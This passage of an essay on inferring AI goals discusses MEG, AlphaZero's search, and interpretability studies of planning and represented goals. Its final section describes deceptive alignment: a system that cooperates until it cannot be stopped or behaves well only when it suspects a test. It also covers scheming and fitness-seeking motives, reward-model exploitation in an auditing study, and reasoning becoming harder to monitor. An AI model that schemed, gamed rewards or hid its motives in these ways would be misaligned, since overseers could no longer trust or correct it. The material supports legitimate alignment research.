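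This objection is mostly mistaken about MEG. Nothing the mouse does in a grid without cheese affects whether it gets cheese, so its score is 0 by MacDermott and colleagues' theorem, and the stone scores 0 for the same reason. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may cover the stone, but add that 0 is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally directed at the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence. No behaviour in that grid could show whether a mouse wants cheese, and a score of 0 does not imply that it doesn't.

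They think the answer for the black hole depends on how one sets up the problem. But the proof requires only that all policies earn the same average reward. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy earns the same and the score is 0. If the mouse earns more by getting there sooner, its moves can affect the reward and the score may be positive, but that is a different goal.

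Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no answer for the stone or the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method could in theory also deal with them because it takes limited abilities into account. Full use of either object's abilities achieves no more than chance, so the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero. This seems acceptable, since there is nothing to measure.

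Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is harder to answer. Both mice can smell the cheese and see each other's moves, and each wants to reach the cheese first. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed probabilities, so it cannot represent this mutual reasoning. Methods from game theory can, but they point out that these methods need further assumptions about the players and that the calculations grow exponentially.

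Go is a game for two players, so the objection applies to AlphaZero. An observer can avoid it by fixing the opponent's policy and treating the opponent as part of the environment. The theorems then hold, but the score depends on the opponent, and no theorem specifies which opponent to use. If the opponent always resigns on its first turn, AlphaZero's moves have no effect on the result, and it scores 0 for the goal of winning. The same policy would score far higher against a strong player.

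Deciding how finely to specify a goal is just as difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or just to have it. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win in under an hour. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with the same conditions plus another.

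Tests in new situations can answer some of these questions. For example, one can replace the cheese with a different piece and see whether the mouse goes for it. But the theorem about pseudo-terminal goals shows that the general problem is worse, because defining goals by the final position of a game instead of its result can raise the score and never lowers it. Defining them by the system's own actions gives every deterministic policy the maximum score, including always passing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which outcomes a goal may refer to. They note that one could instead penalise complicated reward functions, as Campolo's proposal about short descriptions would. That requires choosing the size of the penalty.

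Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on choices that the behaviour does not dictate, but this does not make the score arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the possible goals, the available actions, the opponent and the model of mistakes should calculate the same number for the same policy, and they can check whether the goal continues to predict its moves. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. They would rather study how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, looking at features such as persistence without attributing goals. But a researcher who wants to know whether an agent persists must first decide what it is persisting in, and so still has to work out how to specify a goal.

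## Goals seen in behaviour and goals represented inside the system

An observer who infers AlphaZero's goal only from its moves has to assume something about how the program turns goals into moves. Someone who can inspect the program's internals might be able to check that assumption, or even find the goal itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one way to define optimisation and contrasted it with the "very mechanistic" definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires an internal search. Since the paper appeared, researchers have disagreed about whether an objective found inside a system adds anything to one inferred from its behaviour.

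### The tree and the Atari player

In 2019 Tom Everitt, who later worked on the block-building tests of language models, said he doubted whether the distinction between the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective was real or important. One of his examples was a tree, which behaves as if it maximises the sunlight on its leaves. This description helps predict what the tree will do, whether or not anything in the tree performs a search. His other example was DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. Once trained, it behaves as if it maximises the score, although Everitt thought it does no active search while playing.

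Everitt thought that either the behavioural or the internal objective could be the better predictor of what a system will do in situations unlike its training. DQN will keep pursuing the score in new situations as long as its estimates of future score remain accurate. Conversely, a system may have an explicit internal objective that predicts very little. Suppose a program plans by tree search, using a model of its environment learned from experience. Its mesa-objective is the expected return. In an unfamiliar environment the learned model may be badly wrong, so the program may choose a plan that scores best according to the model but achieves almost nothing in the real environment.

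In a tentative rebuttal, one of the paper's authors argued that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective is a leaky abstraction, and that it would help to know where it fails. If we know only that a system looks as if it optimises for X, we don't know why that description works, so we can't predict when it will stop working. But if we know that the system uses an evaluation of X to make decisions, we can expect failures where the evaluation no longer connects properly to the rest of the system. On this view, Everitt's planner with the broken model counts in favour of looking inside, because anyone who knew that the program relied on a learned model would have expected it to fail in this way.

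KataGo's loss of ring-shaped groups partly supports the reply. An observer who knew only that KataGo plays to win had no reason to expect it to lose to a program that amateurs can beat. An observer who knew that its choices depend on learned forecasts would have known where to look for weaknesses, but not that the weakness involved rings.

The author also questioned whether DQN really lacks an internal objective. At each step, DQN estimates the future score for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. This is a rudimentary form of optimisation, and if training has gone well, the estimates represent the objective. Other methods, such as PPO, directly adjust the probabilities of actions to earn more reward, and the part of the network that chooses actions need not contain an estimate of reward. Everitt accepted that PPO might have been a better example. The author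 suggested comparing how coherent the two kinds of agents' preferences are, to test whether representing an objective makes behaviour more consistent.

Following Dennett, Everitt still held that it is right to think of the tree as an agent, whether the tree does the relevant computation or evolution did it beforehand. He made exceptions for consciousness and for some self-reflective skills that would be hard to compute in advance. His view seems right for predicting what a tree will do in an ordinary forest, but where the computation happens matters when circumstances change faster than evolution can respond.

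One alignment researcher places human drives on a spectrum. At one end is breathing, where the goal is hardly distinguishable from the behaviour. At the other end are curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which specify almost nothing about how to act, so people have to reason out what to do. For nearly all of human history, nobody did anything that could have eradicated a disease. Then, very suddenly on an evolutionary timescale, people eradicated smallpox. An outside observer might have thought humans had acquired a new drive, but they had the same drives and new knowledge. An observer of prehistoric people could have attributed a fear of death to them from their behaviour alone. To expect anything like a vaccine, the observer would also have needed to know that this fear works through general reasoning rather than a fixed set of reactions.

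### AlphaZero taken apart

AlphaZero has three parts that people might have in mind when they say its goal is to win, and the argument applies differently to each.

The training loop changes the network's weights but does nothing during a match.

The raw network, playing without search, takes its moves from p, which it does not calculate from its forecast v. The two outputs share most of the network but have separate final layers, so the network would play the same moves if the layers that produce v were deleted. It represents how well it is doing but does not use that number in its final choice of move, which is a reason not to call v its goal. A system's behaviour can also conflict with its value estimates in practice, as in CoinRun, where the system ran straight past the wall that its critic valued most.

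When the network plays with search, v does influence the moves, through the average Q. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that a reward function can't be a policy's objective, because training normally uses the reward only to adjust the policy between actions, and a system can't pursue something it has no access to. This is true of AlphaZero's raw network. The search is a partial exception, because it gets the true result of any finished game it reaches and relies on v everywhere else. The internal objective therefore consists mostly of learned estimates in the opening and increasingly of true results towards the end.

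### Whether AlphaZero optimises its reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and the writer Gwern Branwen disagree about this mixture. Turner argues that reward shapes the computations inside a network during training, but that this does not make reward the thing the network pursues. Branwen complained that people who argue this way treat AlphaZero, and planning in general, as an annoying exception. Turner answered that AlphaZero is no exception, because its search depends on a learned evaluator, so the whole system may be pursuing something that merely accompanied reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He would agree with Branwen if most of the program's strength came from searching on the true reward, but he thinks it does not.

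Branwen's reply has four steps.

1. If the search runs for long enough, its tree will contain every continuation of the game.
2. Every line then ends in a true result, and the errors in the network's forecasts wash out.
3. So as the program searches more, its choice approaches the best move under the true reward. It would stop capturing pieces, or even lose on purpose, if that earned more.
4. The network is just a cache, which stores the results of search so that the program need not repeat them. Adding a cache to a function doesn't change which function it computes.

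The first two steps are mathematically correct, but they would hold equally for a version of AlphaZero whose network was trained to value captured stones. Given unlimited search, that program would also play perfectly to win. With 800 simulations a move, it would try to capture stones throughout the opening, because hardly any simulation would reach the end of the game. The result about unlimited search therefore depends on the rules built into the search and doesn't establish what the program pursues in a real match. More search doesn't quickly remove the errors either, as KataGo's losses to the ring-capturing adversary showed. The comparison with a cache also assumes that the network has stored approximately the right values, which Turner doubts.

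Branwen also cited the way such programs give up territory or pieces when ahead and take big risks when behind. This is better evidence, because a network that had learned to value captures would have steered the search away from such sacrifices in positions too far from the end for the search to correct it. Training also pushes the network towards estimating the chance of winning, because it compares v with the actual result of each game. If the network overrated captures in positions where they lose, self-play would correct the error wherever such positions came up. AlphaZero's estimate is therefore probably close to its chance of winning in the kinds of position that self-play produces. Training does not ensure this in other positions, as KataGo's misjudgement of rings shows.

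Some of the disagreement is about words. Turner counts winning itself as something that merely accompanied the reward, whereas Branwen treats winning and maximising the reward as the same. For AlphaZero, the same move is best for both goals in every position, so nobody could distinguish them by observing its play.

A third possibility is that the program has many goals and none of them is winning. The researcher who described the spectrum of drives predicted that AlphaGo would turn out to have many separate drives covering the various situations that arise in Go, rather than an abstract drive to win that it reasons about. The researcher thought this would be hard to settle without better tools for looking inside the program. Another participant also expected many drives, but thought that training would have shaped them all towards victory. In that case "it plays to win" would describe the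 program's behaviour very well, although nothing inside it represented winning. This is plausible for the raw network, but less so for the program with its search running, because the search compares moves by a single quantity in every position.

### Which parts would adapt to new rules

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that can be applied to each part separately. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. To make this precise, the paper uses a causal graph that includes ordinary variables, such as a move and a result, and a *mechanism* for each variable, which is the rule that determines its value. The test is to change the mechanism by which moves lead to results and check whether the mechanism that chooses the moves changes in response.

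Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat attached to a heater. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by their definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a changed environment but a policy generally does not once training has stopped.

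Take the earlier case of reversed scoring in Go, in which the side with the lower score wins.

| Part of AlphaZero | Response to the new rule |
|---|---|
| Training loop | Produces a program that plays for a lower score |
| Raw network after training | Plays the same moves as before |
| Network with search, old rules in the search | Plays the same moves as before |
| Network with search, new rules in the search | Adapts near the end of the game, but hardly at all in the opening |

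A small calculation shows how the last case works. Take a move that would have won under the old rule. The network's forecast for the positions it leads to is still 0.8, but any finished game now counts as −1. If a fraction f of the simulations beyond this move reach finished games, then

Q = 0.8 · (1 − f) − 1 · f = 0.8 − 1.8f

This is positive as long as f is below 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. For a move that would have lost under the old rule, with a forecast of −0.8, the signs are reversed. If f is the same for both moves, the search therefore keeps choosing the wrong one until about 44% of its simulations reach the end of the game, and practically none do when the search starts from the empty board.

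The training loop passes the test most clearly, but it is the part people are least likely to mean when they say that AlphaZero wants to win. Similarly, if sunlight became harmful, Everitt's existing tree would keep growing towards it, while later generations might not, so the tree would pass the test only together with its evolution. This fits Everitt's view that where the computation happens doesn't matter for calling something an agent. But to predict what this tree or the finished program will do tomorrow, we need to know which part can adapt and how quickly.

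### Planning inside trained networks

DeepMind wrote AlphaZero's search by hand, so we know without an experiment that the program looks ahead. This is harder to establish for networks in which any planning or goal would have to come from training. A network plans if it represents possible future actions or events and these representations influence what it does now. Showing that it also represents a goal would require finding something inside it that stands for the outcome it pursues. A good check is to alter that thing and see whether the system pursues a different outcome with its skills intact.

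In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. Their method relies on the network keeping a separate set of internal values, or *activations*, for each square of the board. They chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered version in which the original solution no longer works. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered version, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move.

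Most squares made little difference, but the square Leela would move to on its *following* turn often made a large difference, even though the network only has to output its current move. Jenner and colleagues also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They trained a *probe*, a small separate model that reads the network's activations, to predict the best move two turns ahead, after Leela's own move and the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

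This is good evidence of planning, because changing the representation of a future move changes the present one. The evidence covers only a short horizon and positions chosen to require calculation, so it doesn't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. It also doesn't identify a goal, because nobody located a component that represents checkmate or winning and could be reversed to make the network play skilfully to lose. The network might look ahead because this helps it reproduce the moves of the search that trained it.

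In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found more elaborate planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level impossible. The agent has no built-in search or model of the game, but probes could read a plan from its activations. For each square, they predicted the direction in which the agent would later step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it.

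The agent develops its plan over several rounds of internal computation. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and it solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before moving. This benefit emerged in training along with the plans. When Bush and colleagues added the probe's patterns to the activations to represent a different route, the agent often took that route. This is stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe alone, since a probe may detect information that the network never uses.

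The Sokoban agent comes closer than Leela to having a represented goal. Its routes extend backwards from the marked squares, so it must be treating those squares as destinations. But the interventions only changed how the agent got a box to its destination. They did not give it an aim other than putting boxes on marked squares. They show that the plans are real, but not whether the agent separately represents what the plans are for.

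### Looking for the goal itself

The best evidence of a represented goal comes from a system that has not been shown to plan. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes, with the cheese in or near the top right corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, each a grid of activations, that track the position of the cheese. By changing these activations, they could make the mouse head for a square where there was no cheese. The network could still find its way through the maze to the new destination.

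This passes the check only in part. The researchers could redirect the mouse to some squares more easily than to others, and it still tended to head for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that its representations of them are redundant and spread over many components. This conclusion fits Turner's general view of trained networks and explains the behaviour more clearly than a single goal does. An observer could say that the mouse wants cheese when it is near the cheese and wants the corner otherwise, and the researchers could intervene on one goal and see how far the other persisted.

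In larger systems, researchers have mostly had to rely on probes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B's activations while the model crossed the grids. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal square, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This shows that the model represents where the goal square is, but not that it represents reaching the square as something to achieve, because it would also need to represent the location in order to describe the grid or avoid the square.

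In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness without looking for any particular goal. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, they trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it had been trained with sparse or dense rewards. A sparse reward is given for only a few outcomes, such as reaching an exit, and a dense one for many. The method assumes that sparse rewards tend to produce goal-directed systems. Such a classifier may detect a difference between two styles of training, but this does not show that a system plans or represents a goal. To detect goal-directedness, the classifier would also have to work on systems trained quite differently, in which the traces left by sparse rewards might not coincide with the pursuit of a goal.

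Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can succeed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal has no unique signature in a network because different weights can implement the same goal, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*.

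The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Sorting points into two classes is hardly a goal in the sense that matters for a Go program, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the kind of probe they used may explain the failure. Raw weights are also especially hard to interpret, because the units in a network's hidden layers can be reordered without changing what the network does. Mini and colleagues avoided these problems by studying one network in detail, using its activations and testing their interpretation by intervening on the network. Multiple realisability suggests that it will be hard to build a detector that works on every system, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding the goal of a particular system.

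Two other arguments by Rajcic and Søgaard are more troublesome. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may internally represent only something yellow. Its goal then depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings, so examining its brain alone could not reveal that it is after cheese. They also cite an experiment in which El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in the brains of mice track progress through a task with a familiar structure. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the mice need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. By analogy, a Go network might represent how well a game is going without separately representing victory. A researcher who looked only for a representation of victory would find nothing, even though the network's play was directed at winning.

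### Good behaviour for a hidden reason

The failures of behavioural prediction considered so far were mostly accidents, but a system might also behave well because it has a different goal and expects good behaviour to serve that goal for now. In the 2019 discussion, one commenter said that the distinction between mesa-objectives and behavioural objectives might be most useful in this case. A deceptive system would give itself a behavioural objective like the base objective in order to achieve its mesa-objective later.

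The reply was that a complete behavioural objective would already cover the later betrayal. Suppose a system wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It cooperates with its training until it can no longer be stopped, then turns everything it can reach into paperclips. "Maximise paperclips" fits all of this behaviour, including the cooperation, so the behavioural objective was the same as the mesa-objective from the start.

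This is correct if the behavioural objective describes what the system would do in every situation. But an observer in the cooperative period has seen none of the situations in which the system would defect, so the observations don't help distinguish a helpful system from one that is waiting to defect. With a Go program, an observer can usually create the missing situation by playing one game. For the paperclip system, the decisive situation is one in which nobody can stop it, and testing it there would be reckless. A simulation may not help, since the system could behave well whenever it suspects a test. Evidence from inside the system is valuable here because it might reveal how the system would act in a situation that nobody can safely create.

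Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out how many motives could produce the same good behaviour in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat an AI system's decisions as the product of various patterns of cognition, which gain or lose influence during training according to the behaviour they lead to. Training selects a pattern if the resulting actions earn reward, whatever the reason behind them. They describe three broad types of motivation that would do well:

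- *Fitness-seeking*. The system wants reward, or whatever else leads training to reinforce it.
- *Scheming*. The system wants some long-term result and seeks reward now in order to keep its influence for later.
- *A kludge*. The system has a collection of drives, none of which is to do well in training, but which together produce the rewarded behaviour.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can all earn the same reward in training and then act differently after deployment. A fitness-seeker may behave badly once it can get credit without doing the task, a schemer may do so once it has enough power, and a kludge may fail in situations where its drives no longer work together. Since selection by behaviour does not separate the three, Mallen and Shlegeris look to other considerations, such as which motivations are simpler or easier for training to find. These give some basis for a forecast,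 but a much less certain one than a test in which the motives lead to different actions. These motives are not limited to elaborate planners. The collection of drives that the researcher expected to find in AlphaGo would be a kludge, and nobody could distinguish it from a desire to win by watching ordinary games.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could uncover a language model's hidden motive. They trained the model to exploit known errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It learned to do whatever it believed these programs would rate highly, including things training had never rewarded it for. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three succeeded by searching the training data, trying unusual prompts and using tools that identify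 features in the model's activations. The fourth team, which failed, could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

One failure does not prove that conversation is insufficient, and the successful teams also used evidence from outside the model. The training data were particularly helpful because the researchers had planted documents describing the errors. A motive that arose on its own would leave no such documents, and a system trying to hide it might be harder to investigate.

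Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than interpreting its activations, and it sometimes reveals a motive that can't be determined from the model's actions alone. This works only as long as the reasoning is understandable and reflects what drives the actions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.
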